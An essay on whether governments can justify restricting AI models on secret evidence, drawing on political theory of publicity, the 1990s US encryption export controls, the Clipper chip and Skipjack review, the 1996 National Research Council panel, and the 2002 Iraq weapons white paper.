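# Secret evidence and the public case for restricting AI

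## Public justification and the kinds of secret evidence

Democratic governments normally give reasons for the restrictions they impose, and the people and companies affected can normally examine and dispute those reasons. They can't do this when the evidence is secret. Suppose an official at a commerce ministry announces that an AI model is dangerous and orders the company that built it to stop offering it. When reporters ask how she knows, she says that some of the evidence came from an intelligence agency and the rest is a method for making the model help with an attack, and that she can't publish either. She may be right, but she may also be relying on a weak report that nobody outside the ministry has tested, or covering for a decision she made for other reasons. Outsiders can't tell which. A real case arose in June 2026, when a US order took two models of the AI company Anthropic offline.

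Political theorists use the term "public justification" for giving people bound by a rule reasons and evidence they can examine and dispute. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska distinguishes two losses that follow when a government withholds this justification. Citizens cannot hold officials to account for conduct they know nothing about. They also stop being co-authors of the policies they live under, even if the secret decision was a good one.

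### How classification works

Much of the evidence in such disputes is classified information, which a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. In the United States, the president sets the rules by executive order. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009, has three levels based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only officials with specifically delegated power may classify information for the first time. Far more people classify derivatively. For example, an analyst who copies a Secret sentence into a new memo has to mark the memo Secret as well.

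A clearance means the government has investigated a person's background and judged that it can trust them with material up to a certain level. To read a particular file, they also need whoever controls it to accept that they need it for official work, so a lawyer with a Top Secret clearance may still see none of the evidence against her client. This arrangement makes sense for protecting secrets, but it is awkward for public argument because the branch of government that imposes a restriction usually also decides which of its critics may read the evidence.

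Almost everyone who has studied the system thinks it classifies too much, including people who have run it. In 2023 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, said that overclassification "undermines the basic trust that the public has in its government" (quoted in Adam Klein's *AI and Declassification*, 2024). A Defense Department commission called the system overloaded in 1956. The Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory committee, told the president in a 2012 letter that overclassification had compromised the system (cited in Aftergood 2013). Officials have an incentive to overclassify because they rarely suffer for classifying a harmless memo but may lose their careers if they let a real secret out.

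Federal agencies reported 23,421,098 classification activities for fiscal year 2008, a record at the time, according to David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010). In 2015 the government spent over $16 billion on protecting classified information, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016). The increase over the previous two years alone was nearly ten times the annual cost of administering the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens request government records. Agencies are also falling behind on declassification. They must review documents after 25 years, and Klein compares the 4 terabytes of digital records in Bill Clinton's presidential library with the 250 terabytes in Obama's, which reviewers have not yet reached.

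None of these numbers gives the share of secrets that should have been public, because agencies count classification decisions and spending but nobody counts mistakes. Souza and colleagues studied the decisions more directly by training algorithms on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The algorithms used only what an official would have had before sending each cable: the text, subject, keywords, sender and recipient. They picked out 90% of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11% of the others, so classification was far from random. But when the researchers reviewed the errors, they found many cables that officials had overclassified and many that they had underclassified. They also said they knew of no controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what to classify. An outsider who hears that evidence "is classified" therefore learns that someone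 applied a rule, but not much about how much harm disclosure would do.

### Four reasons for withholding evidence

Freedom-of-information laws allow requests to be refused on many grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) lists among them personal privacy, trade secrets, defence, international negotiations and the worry that laypeople will misread a technical document. When a government restricts a technology, four reasons for secrecy matter most: protecting sources and methods, limiting information hazards, keeping commercial secrets and avoiding embarrassment. Officials often group these under "national security", which is convenient but probably a mistake, because each reason leaves a different part of the evidence free to be published.

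Sources and methods are the people, devices and techniques by which agencies gather intelligence. If a ministry publishes a remark that a foreign engineer made in a meeting of five people, the foreign security service has five people to investigate. The ministry can usually still publish its conclusion, the broad kind of evidence behind it, and the caveats about how uncertain a finding is or which agency disagrees with it. An agency seldom endangers an informant by admitting that it has low confidence in a view, so protecting sources and methods rarely justifies removing caveats. When a passage must be removed, two Canadian oversight bodies replace it with a short general description in square brackets so that readers can follow the argument. Klein sensibly adds that the body that wrote the report should draft the words in the brackets, not the agency reviewing it for secrets.

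The argument for protecting sources and methods has no obvious limit, because almost any fact could be a fragment of something larger. In 1980 the activist Morton Halperin sued for the names and fees of private lawyers whom the CIA had hired. The CIA replied that a trained analyst could infer the size of a covert operation from the size of a legal bill. Judge Malcolm Wilkey ruled for the agency, reasoning that a court without expertise must give the agency's statements substantial weight. The reviewer who recounts the case in the Claremont Review of Books plainly finds this ruling hard to accept. Language models have made the CIA's worry somewhat less far-fetched. Klein explains that a foreign agency could use one to guess redacted words from the surrounding text and the length of the black box. He still thinks that a drastic cut in disclosure would damage public trust too much.

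An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as instructions that help someone cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2011 paper that sorted such risks into types, three of which matter for AI. A data hazard comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can help a capable person even without the detail. An attention hazard arises when someone points out that an already public fact is important. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, can involve all three. The exact text of the input is a data hazard, and news that a certain style of trick works is an idea hazard. An official warning that a named model gives unusually good help with a certain crime may by itself create an attention hazard.

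Even so, a government can publish test results while withholding the dangerous details. It can say who ran the tests, how many attempts they made, how often the safeguards failed and what kind of harm the answers could help cause. It can also say how much the model adds to what a search engine or a rival model already provides. A failure rate means very little without that comparison. Unlike a dangerous pathogen sequence, an input that gets past a model's safeguards can become safer to publish over time. Once the company has blocked it, there is less reason to keep it secret, unless it also works on other models.

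The classification system is also poorly suited to information hazards. A university researcher with no clearance may discover the dangerous input. The evidence would then never have been a state secret, and having a clearance would be a poor test of who can judge it.

Commercial secrets include a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work), its training methods and the company's customer records. Disclosing them mainly harms the company. Officials can describe how the model behaved in tests without revealing how it was built. Procurement agencies similarly protect competing bids by keeping them confidential until after the decision. More importantly, a company can waive protection of its own secrets. If the restricted company asks the government to publish the evidence, commercial confidentiality is no longer a reason to withhold it, except where it includes another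 firm's secrets.

No official gives avoiding embarrassment as a reason for secrecy. Obama's order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment, and anything an agency withholds only to avoid embarrassment could be released immediately. This motive is hard to recognise because officials give other reasons, sometimes the need for candour. When the British government refused to release Cabinet minutes about the decision to go to war in Iraq, the attorney general argued that ministers must be able to challenge each other in private. That interest is real, but the Information Commissioner observed, in a passage that Mokrosinska quotes, that if ministers vetoed most orders to release Cabinet minutes, their power to block disclosure in "exceptional" cases would cover practically every important case. Selective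 release is a better clue than the stated reason. If an agency declassifies sensitive material that supports its case but withholds equally sensitive material that weakens it, it is protecting something other than its sources.

William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, proposed a general rule of releasing the politically significant information that the public needs for a decision and keeping the technical detail secret. This is about right as a starting point. Klein objects that the few people who know the secrets would decide which information is which, and would be tempted to label every awkward item as technical detail.

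### The argument for publicity

The classic case against secret policy comes from Immanuel Kant. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he held that actions affecting the rights of others are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. The test is whether the principle could survive an announcement, though Kant does not require anyone to make one. It can show that a principle is wrong but not that it is right. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whenever doing so would make its territory tidier. The state could never admit to this principle, because its small neighbours would unite against it at once.

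An obvious objection to Kant's test is that some decent policies also fail if disclosed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on the local mafia, which would fail if the police announced its date. The raid passes the test if we state the principle behind it more generally, since the police can publicly say "we sometimes raid criminal gangs without warning" and their raids will still work. But Kant didn't say how generally to state the principle, and almost any policy passes if its principle is general enough. The philosopher David Luban helpfully suggests that failure under publicity should count against a policy only if the people who would frustrate it have a morally respectable ground for doing so. Small states resisting conquest have such a ground, but gangsters evading arrest do not.

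On Luban's version, the official from the opening example could defend a principle such as "restrict models that give serious help to attackers, publish the finding and protect the informant". Attackers might want to defeat it, but their wishes carry no weight. She could not defend "restrict companies that have annoyed the ministry, and cite intelligence as the reason", because judges, voters and the company would rightly obstruct that policy if they heard of it. But both policies produce the same press release, so the public cannot tell from it which one she is following.

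Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, disagreed with Kant. He thought secrecy could make an action right that would be wrong if done openly, and that the enlightened should keep this opinion itself comparatively secret. His view is consistent, but it is hard to see how a democracy could adopt it, because citizens cannot consent to an arrangement they don't know exists.

John Rawls shifted the question from the principle behind a policy to the reasons that citizens owe one another. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that officials and citizens should use "public reason" on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. This means relying on reasons that others could reasonably accept, drawing on common sense and undisputed scientific conclusions. "This model helps people attack hospitals" is a public reason in that people of every religion and party can accept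 it as a ground for action, but if the evidence is secret, they cannot find out whether it is true. Rawls's account therefore strongly supports publishing the standard for judging a model dangerous, but it helps less with facts that only a few people are allowed to see. Withdrawing a commercial product may also fall outside the constitutional questions on which he made public reason a strict duty.

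Defenders of secrecy often appeal to necessity. Gabriel Schoenfeld, whose argument Mokrosinska examines, defends the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, by calling self-preservation the most fundamental business of democratic government. A more careful version gives accountability priority until a threat becomes grave enough to override it. Mokrosinska answers that such thresholds shift, because every new threat differs from the ones they were set for, and an official can always argue that the old limit does not fit the new danger. This objection seems especially apt for AI, where each generation of models does something its predecessors could not.

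She allows something weaker, which the philosopher David Owen calls vindication. An official acts without justification, and the community later finds no reason to regret the act, though it remains unjustified. People can look back only on what somebody eventually shows them, so a government that hopes for vindication has to plan to release the evidence.

### Approving the rules of secrecy, and the problem of the overseer

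If some secrecy is unavoidable, the public might still control its terms. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Dennis Thompson (1999) argues that democracy requires publicity, yet some policies that a democracy may legitimately choose require secrecy. He proposes second-order publicity, in which the public debates and approves the rules on what may be kept secret, while the secrets themselves stay secret. For example, a legislature could let a testing agency withhold the text of a jailbreak for a year, provided it publishes the failure rate at once and names the people who checked it. Citizens would have a say in these conditions, and could change them, without reading the jailbreak.

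Second-order publicity has two limits. It requires a rule that existed before the emergency, so an official who improvises cannot rely on it. It also cannot show that an official applied the rule honestly in a particular case. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* returns to Thompson's defence through the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that a valid command binds because of who issued it, whatever its merits. If so, a company might have to obey a restriction before seeing the evidence, but whether anyone should believe the official would remain an open question.

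People also need to know that a secret exists before they can debate it publicly. Pozen builds on this point with a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding a particular thing from them, and deep when they do not know that there is anything to ask about. When a ministry announces an order but withholds its grounds, those grounds are a shallow secret. The secret is deep if the ministry instead speaks privately to a company, which then drops a model and cites technical reasons. The difference is practical as well as moral because, as the blog Unredacted noted in *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), nobody can file a request for a document without some idea that it exists.

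Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. While only the agency's leadership and a few White House officials know, everyone who knows has similar training and loyalties. If a few Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law against assassination, also learn of the plot, it may not go ahead, even though the public still knows nothing. So a government can make a secret much shallower without publishing it. When a restriction on an AI model rests on secret evidence, sharing that evidence with one engineer who is free to object could matter more than sharing it with twenty more intelligence officers.

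In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that a court or a panel of experts could settle disputes between the president and Congress over access to secrets. He raises three objections to such a "secrecy regulator". Outsiders would lack the political knowledge to tell a cover-up from delicate diplomacy. They could not weigh the harms objectively, because people who prize public participation value disclosure differently from people who prize security. And politicians would eventually try to capture the office. The last objection is the strongest, since the regulator would have to work in secret, and then, he asks, "how can we ascertain their disinterestedness?" The same problem applies to legislators on oversight committees. Sagar saw this confirmed in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that a secret US court had approved large surveillance programmes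 and the public became suspicious of the court too.

The law professor Eric Posner, in *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*, finds one remaining check in Sagar's account, which he calls "meta-oversight". Voters can punish a president who claims too much secrecy, even though they cannot punish abuses they have not heard of. Posner admits that this check is weak, because voters cannot tell whether a claim of secrecy is excessive without knowing what harm disclosure would do, and that is usually secret as well.

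Sagar is right that no overseer who works in secret can prove good faith to the public, but some overseers deserve less distrust than others. He recommends that presidents share secrets with people whose partisan interests differ from their own, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he put the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox in charge of the army and navy departments. Outsiders learn something real from a reviewer's silence when the reviewer would gain from finding fault and may say in public "we looked, and we disagree", but they learn almost nothing when the ministry picked the reviewer and can dismiss them.

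Ashley Deeks, a scholar of national security law, sees some value even in reasons that the government never makes public. Deeks (2020) lists their audiences as the officials who carry out a decision, later administrations, foreign allies and an imagined public that would judge the reasoning if it were disclosed. An official who must write down her reasons may notice that they are weak, and her successors will be able to read them.

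Deeks's later book, *The Double Black Box* (2025), describes how AI makes the checking harder. National security decisions are already a black box to the public, and AI systems are often black boxes to their own users. When an agency relies on such a system, even the officials in charge may not fully understand why they reached a conclusion. The book is about the government's own use of AI, but the point also applies to restrictions on AI, because officials may hold secret test results that they cannot explain either. In Just Security, an online forum on security law, Deeks lists technology companies among the possible checks and notes that they have expertise the government lacks. Unlike a conversation that a spy overheard, a model can be run again, so a company can test whether its own model behaves as the government claims, provided the government tells it what to look for.

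Four questions follow from these arguments, and they apply to any restriction that rests on evidence the public cannot see.

1. What did the government withhold? It may have kept back a name or a recipe, or it may have kept back the caveats, the legal standard or the existence of the decision itself, and the last three are much harder to defend.
2. For which reason did it withhold each part? "National security" is too broad an answer, since what protects an informant will not explain silence about a failure rate.
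3. Who independent of the government could check the evidence? It matters whether those people had the technical skill to judge it, whether the government chose them, and whether they could disagree in public.
4. When would the rest come out? A date, or an event such as the repair of a flaw, commits the government to a later judgement on its claims. Without one, the evidence joins the queue for review in 25 years.

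## Encryption controls in the 1990s and the panel that saw the secrets

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. For most of history governments were its main users, but by the early 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted it too. The US government tried to limit the strength of the encryption American companies could sell abroad, and to make sure that police could read messages encrypted with products sold at home. It kept much of its reasoning classified. Congress then asked a committee of outsiders to study the policy, and most of its members saw the classified material.

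### Export limits and key lengths

The strength of a well-designed cipher depends mainly on the length of its key, measured in bits. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In mid-1995 two independent groups broke the 40-bit keys in the export version of the Netscape browser, according to *Encryption and U.S. Law*, though this took many machines and days of work. A 56-bit key, the length used in the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many possible values.

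An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. The United States has applied such controls to AI chips since 2022. Until late 1996, the State Department treated most strong encryption as a munition. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the report of the National Research Council committee, describes how the licensing worked. Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if it used approved algorithms and 40-bit keys. Banks and US-controlled firms could usually get licences for stronger encryption for their own use, and everyone else needed case-by-case approval.

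A company had little recourse if the State Department refused its application. The department could take as long as it liked to decide and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review the decision. The department also set out the technical conditions for the 40-bit exemption in its own newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

The committee concluded from talks with senior officials that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes foreign messages harder to read, and to give the government an early look at commercial products and some influence over them. Intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run whatever they did. None of this seems to have needed much secrecy, and officials could have argued openly for a policy of delay.

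### Key escrow and the Clipper chip

The police worried instead about crime. *Crime and Crypto on Information Superhighway*, by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, describes encryption as a protection against espionage and fraud that can also enable crime. On April 16, 1993, the White House responded by announcing what it called a voluntary programme, according to a report for USACM (1994), a policy committee of American computer scientists. Manufacturers would build a chip called Clipper into telephones to encrypt calls strongly, but the government would hold a copy of the key.

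This arrangement is called key escrow, and in Clipper's case it worked as follows.

1. The factory gave each chip a permanent secret key, split that key into two parts, and deposited one with the Commerce Department and the other with the Treasury.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data along with the scrambled speech. The block contained the chip's serial number and the temporary key for that call, which the chip had locked with its permanent key.
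3. Police tapping the line read the serial number and took it to the two departments with proof of a court order.
4. The departments handed over their parts, and the police joined them, unlocked the temporary key and listened to both sides of the conversation.

The National Research Council found that the officials who designed Clipper had hardly consulted industry or academic researchers, and the announcement surprised both groups. The government adopted the standard in February 1994 even though nearly everyone who submitted public comments condemned it. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone units, and some of those did not contain the chip.

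Clipper also used a secret cipher, Skipjack, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Sceptics suspected that the agency had built in a back door that would let it listen without the escrowed keys, but they could not check.

### "If you knew what we knew"

The official case for secrecy was older than Clipper. In a 1982 magazine article, Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, rejected the complaint that the government had not made its case for restraining the publication of technical work. He wrote that the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself. If he was right, officials could not give critics the reasons they were demanding.

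Using secret intelligence to make a public case can compromise its source. After a bomb killed an American soldier in a West Berlin disco in 1986, press reports revealed that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about the attack. Libya changed its codes and bought advanced equipment from a Swiss firm. A senior American official called that purchase one of the harmful consequences of using the intercepts to win over allies and the public.

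The National Research Council described a common refrain among defenders of secret policies in the encryption debate: "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us." The committee accepted that the claim might be true. It objected that the people who most need persuading suspect officials of using classification to hide a bad policy, and they are the least likely to take an official's word. The committee also noted that the government had never fully explained why it had rejected certain other policies, which left critics guessing about the options as well as the evidence.

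The slogan was an especially weak defence of Clipper. Administration officials told the committee that the chip was more or less irrelevant to foreign intelligence, since a foreign government would be unlikely to buy a telephone if Washington had announced that it held a key to it. The case for Clipper rested on domestic wiretaps, and the police could mostly make that case in public.

### Five reviewers in five weeks

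The government did let a few outsiders examine Skipjack. At President Clinton's direction, the acting head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was promoting the standard, invited experts to study the cipher and publish their findings. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) presented their conclusions on July 28, about five weeks after their first meeting with the NSA.

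The reviewers considered two ways of breaking the cipher. The first was to try every key. Skipjack's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so an attacker faced about 17 million times as many possibilities. If the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack this way to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1993. The second was to find a mathematical shortcut. The reviewers saw no significant risk of one, but they admitted that a full evaluation would take many years of labour that they did not have. They had concentrated on how the NSA designed and tested the cipher, and had run some tests of their own on an NSA computer with help from the agency's staff.

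The panel also reported that Skipjack would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked. The government kept it secret for other reasons. A rival could copy the cipher into telephones that left out the police access, and analysts abroad could learn classified design techniques from it. This was useful to establish because the public then knew which harms the secrecy was meant to prevent.

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. By July 2, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) had shown how to break a variant of the cipher with 3 of its 320 XOR operations removed. These are simple steps that combine two strings of bits, and without those 3, a personal computer could break the cipher in seconds. The published version, *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1999), concluded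 that Skipjack did not have a large margin of safety. The attack did not work on the real cipher, so it did not overturn the 1993 verdict. But in about a week, outsiders working without restrictions had learned how small a change would make the design fail, which no one could have known from reading the panel's report.

A more embarrassing flaw lay outside the cipher, in the rest of the system, which the reviewers had put off judging until a final report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge the block of data that gave the police access and so keep Skipjack's protection while shutting the police out.

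### The National Research Council's committee

In November 1993, Congress had called for a broader study. Public Law 103-160 required the secretary of defense to commission it from the National Research Council, the working arm of the private, non-profit National Academies. The study had to assess how encryption affected national security, law enforcement, business and privacy, and what export controls were costing industry. The law also required the NSA and other defence agencies to cooperate fully.

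The council appointed sixteen people under Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago. They included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA; Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general; Ray Ozzie, who designed commercial software; and Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who had helped invent public-key encryption and had been arguing with the NSA since the 1970s. Dam wrote that at first they wondered whether they could talk to one another at all.

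Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had full clearances. The whole committee met on 23 days for briefings and argument, and smaller groups attended about a dozen more meetings. The members also held open sessions and read nearly a hundred emails from the public. They did not publish what they saw in the classified briefings, but they did say, as one example, that agencies had told them about the intelligence activities of various countries.

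According to the National Research Council, the committee's cleared members unanimously agreed that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information. The secrets mattered for particular operations but not for the general direction of policy. An official deciding how to treat a certain country tomorrow has to know what that country's spies are doing, but someone deciding whether Americans should be able to sell strong encryption needs to know only that some countries will be friendly and others hostile. The committee published its whole argument, with no classified annex or secret version of the report.

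Its main recommendations were these:

- No law should ban the manufacture, sale or use of any form of encryption within the United States.
- The executive and Congress should make encryption policy through open public discussion and the rule of law.
- The government should relax export controls step by step without abolishing them. Products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and stronger ones should go quickly to approved companies that agreed to provide decrypted information in response to lawful requests.
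- The government should try key escrow for its own communications and stop pushing it on everyone else.
- Congress should consider making it a crime to use encrypted communications with intent to commit a federal crime, and agencies should get more money for new technical ways of gathering evidence.

The critics won only in part. The committee recommended keeping some export controls to buy time for the intelligence agencies, and it accepted that encryption would seriously impair some criminal investigations. At the press conference on May 30, 1996, Dam said that treating so much of the policy as top secret had produced distrust and made consensus impossible. In *NRC's CRISIS report*, Gillogly (1996) passed Dam's statement to the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members included some of the government's fiercest opponents. The civil liberties group CDT was delighted, and announced in *NRC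 Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996) that officials could no longer tell critics they would understand if they knew the secrets. CDT was right about the general argument, though officials could still say this about a particular case.

### How the claims held up

The administration did not give way at once. In late 1996 the president moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's and eased the rules for banks and for products with key recovery, a looser successor to Clipper's escrow. The Justice Department was still arguing for key recovery in September 1997, when Litt (1997), in *Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption*, told a House subcommittee that much of the world was coming to agree that it was the best approach.

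By 1998 the government was retreating from that position. It relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally and on stronger ones for certain users, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it classed as terrorist. The rules took effect in January 2000. The Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) noted that industry seemed satisfied but privacy groups still worried about surveillance.

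The courts had added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. MIT CSAIL's *Export controls* explains that the rules covered even code posted online where foreigners could get it. Bernstein sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in May 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, a power to stop publication in advance. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced too little judicial review. It did not need to decide whether the intelligence agencies were right about the danger. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place.

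It is hard to say how much the committee contributed to this, because foreign competition, bills in Congress and the lawsuit pushed in the same direction. The committee did get the direction right, and by 2000 the government had gone further than the committee had recommended.

Law enforcement agencies maintain that encryption has seriously harmed their investigations. The FBI has complained for years that it is "going dark", meaning that it has a legal right to evidence it can no longer read. Some of that loss is surely real, but outsiders have struggled to measure it. The bureau said that in 2017 it had failed to get into nearly 7,800 phones and other devices, and its leaders repeated the figure in speeches. In 2018 the FBI admitted that programming errors had inflated the figure considerably. The count didn't need to be secret, and an outside auditor could have caught the mistake early.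 Any losses to the intelligence agencies are even harder to assess.

### How a cleared panel works

A cleared panel is a group of outside experts with security clearances who examine secret evidence and report publicly on it. In the model set by the 1996 committee, a legislature sets the question and orders the agencies to cooperate. An independent body chooses the members, and the government clears them. The members hear the secret case and ask what a suspicious outsider would ask; the committee described itself as a surrogate for such people. They then decide whether the secrets change the answer to the question under public debate. If the secrets don't change it, the members can publish an argument that uses only open facts and add that nothing they saw undermines it. They can also stay available, as the committee did, to answer classified objections in a classified setting.

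The public still has to trust someone, but on a smaller point. Readers of the 1996 report could check its reasoning about markets, computers and crime themselves. They had to trust the members only when they said that the secrets did not overturn that reasoning.

A panel's word is more credible if its members do not share an interest in the answer. Caracristi and Hellman were unlikely to conspire in either direction. The Skipjack panel was weaker in this respect, because an agency promoting Clipper chose the reviewers, and one of them, David Maher, was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone at the time. Members also need to be free to dissent in public. The 1996 committee was unanimous, so it never tested whether an agency would try to censor a minority opinion. A panel's founding rules should let agencies strike out specific secrets but not conclusions.

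Access is harder to guarantee. The committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld a fact or the fact did not exist. It gave two reasons for confidence. Several members had worked with the agencies on classified matters before and heard nothing that contradicted their experience, and the agencies had every incentive to present their best case. That incentive makes it unlikely that the NSA was hiding a decisive argument for export controls, which is what the committee needed to know to answer the slogan. But the agency may still not have volunteered evidence against itself. To find such evidence, a panel needs the right to request documents and question junior analysts, and some idea of what to ask for.

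Speed is a more serious problem for AI. Congress asked for the encryption study in November 1993, the Defense Department signed the contract in September 1994, and the report came out in May 1996. The last clearance arrived about five months after the committee's first meeting. An official who wants a dangerous model offline this week cannot wait thirty months for a review, or even the five weeks the Skipjack reviewers took.

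A government could save much of that time by giving security clearances to a standing group of experts before any emergency and asking them a narrow question, such as whether a certain jailbreak works and how much it helps an attacker. It could also let an urgent order take effect at once and expire unless the panel had reported by a fixed date. The panel would then review a decision already in force, which is worse for the company than a review beforehand but much better than no review.

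The committee's most famous finding may not apply to such an order, because the committee also said that classified details are often important in specific cases, and an order against one model is a specific case. A general debate about how to regulate AI can probably proceed on open evidence, as the encryption debate could. But the only evidence of whether a particular model helped a particular group plan an attack last month may be an intercepted message. In that case, a panel could not tell the public to judge from open facts alone, and could only say whether the message supports the order, and how strongly.

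Recent advice on AI from computer security researchers leans towards wider scrutiny. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from the security field's experience of "many eyes", in which developers invite outsiders to look for weaknesses, act on what they find, and accept that others will learn from the published results. The paper does not favour releasing every detail immediately.

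They favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after allowing time for a repair. The first week of open work on Skipjack showed that a panel of five or sixteen people cannot replace public scrutiny, but the two work well together. The panel could report while the jailbreak is still dangerous, and publication after the repair would let everyone else check the panel's work.

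## Declassified summaries: Iraq in 2002 and Ukraine in 2022

The encryption committee took two and a half years to report. A government that wants support for a policy within weeks usually publishes a declassified summary instead, a public version of a classified assessment with the sensitive parts removed or reworded. Anyone can read it without a clearance. But the officials who remove the sensitive parts can also remove the doubts, and readers can't tell whether they have.

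In autumn 2002 the American and British governments published summaries of their intelligence on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They invaded in March 2003 and found no significant stocks. From late 2021 the same two governments disclosed intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and in February 2022 Russia did. These outcomes alone don't show whether the summaries were faithful to the intelligence, because a summary can be wrong either because the intelligence was mistaken or because the summary distorted it. In the Iraq case, the intelligence was mostly wrong and the summaries also distorted it.

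### The estimate and the white paper

In September 2002, as the Bush administration prepared to ask Congress to authorise force against Iraq, senators requested a National Intelligence Estimate. This is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, and they commonly take months to write one. They finished this one, the CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), in a few weeks. The classified estimate was about 90 pages long, and few legislators read all of it. On October 4, a week before the vote, the CIA gave Congress a 28-page public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*.

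The agencies started writing the white paper before the estimate it supposedly summarised. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, which describes the Senate Intelligence Committee's later findings, they began drafting it in May 2002 because the White House's National Security Council had asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons. When Congress requested an estimate months later, officials merged the existing draft with declassified parts of the new assessment.

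Outsiders could not compare the two documents until July 2003, when the White House released excerpts from the estimate. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints these excerpts and marks what the white paper left out. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) lists the most important changes.

### The aluminium tubes

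Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. A suitable tube can serve as the rotor of a gas centrifuge, which spins uranium at high speed to separate out the kind needed for a bomb. A similar tube can serve as the body of an artillery rocket. Analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, wrote that the tubes were central to the argument that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

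| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the tubes showed | With other purchases, "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort, in the view of most agencies | "of significant concern" |
| Energy Department's view | The tubes "probably are not part of the program" | Department not named |
| INR's view | Tubes "poorly suited" to centrifuges and most likely meant for artillery rockets | "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
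| Whether Iraq had a full nuclear weapons programme | Most agencies said yes; INR found the evidence "inadequate" | "most analysts" say yes; INR not named |
| Earliest bomb without foreign uranium | 2007 to 2009, with moderate confidence; INR could give no date | "the last half of the decade" |

The white paper's passage on the tubes begins by calling the purchases a concern, which nobody disputed. It then says, "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". INR did accept that Saddam Hussein wanted such weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it had not seen a coherent programme to build one. The same sentence adds that all experts agreed the tubes "could be used" in centrifuges, which was perhaps literally true even though they were poorly suited to it. The passage mentions only afterwards that most specialists thought the tubes were intended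 for centrifuges and that some disagreed.

Each of these statements is defensible on its own. Together they stress agreement on the point that divided the agencies, and they conceal who dissented. The Energy Department runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and its technical experts had studied whether the tubes would work as rotors. A reader who knew that those experts had said no might reasonably have given their view more weight than the views of several other agencies combined.

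INR had also given its reasons. Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes, had tested them in a way that suggested another use, and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchases. Publishing how Iraq tested the tubes might have exposed a source, but naming the Energy Department could not have. After the war, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, as INR had thought.

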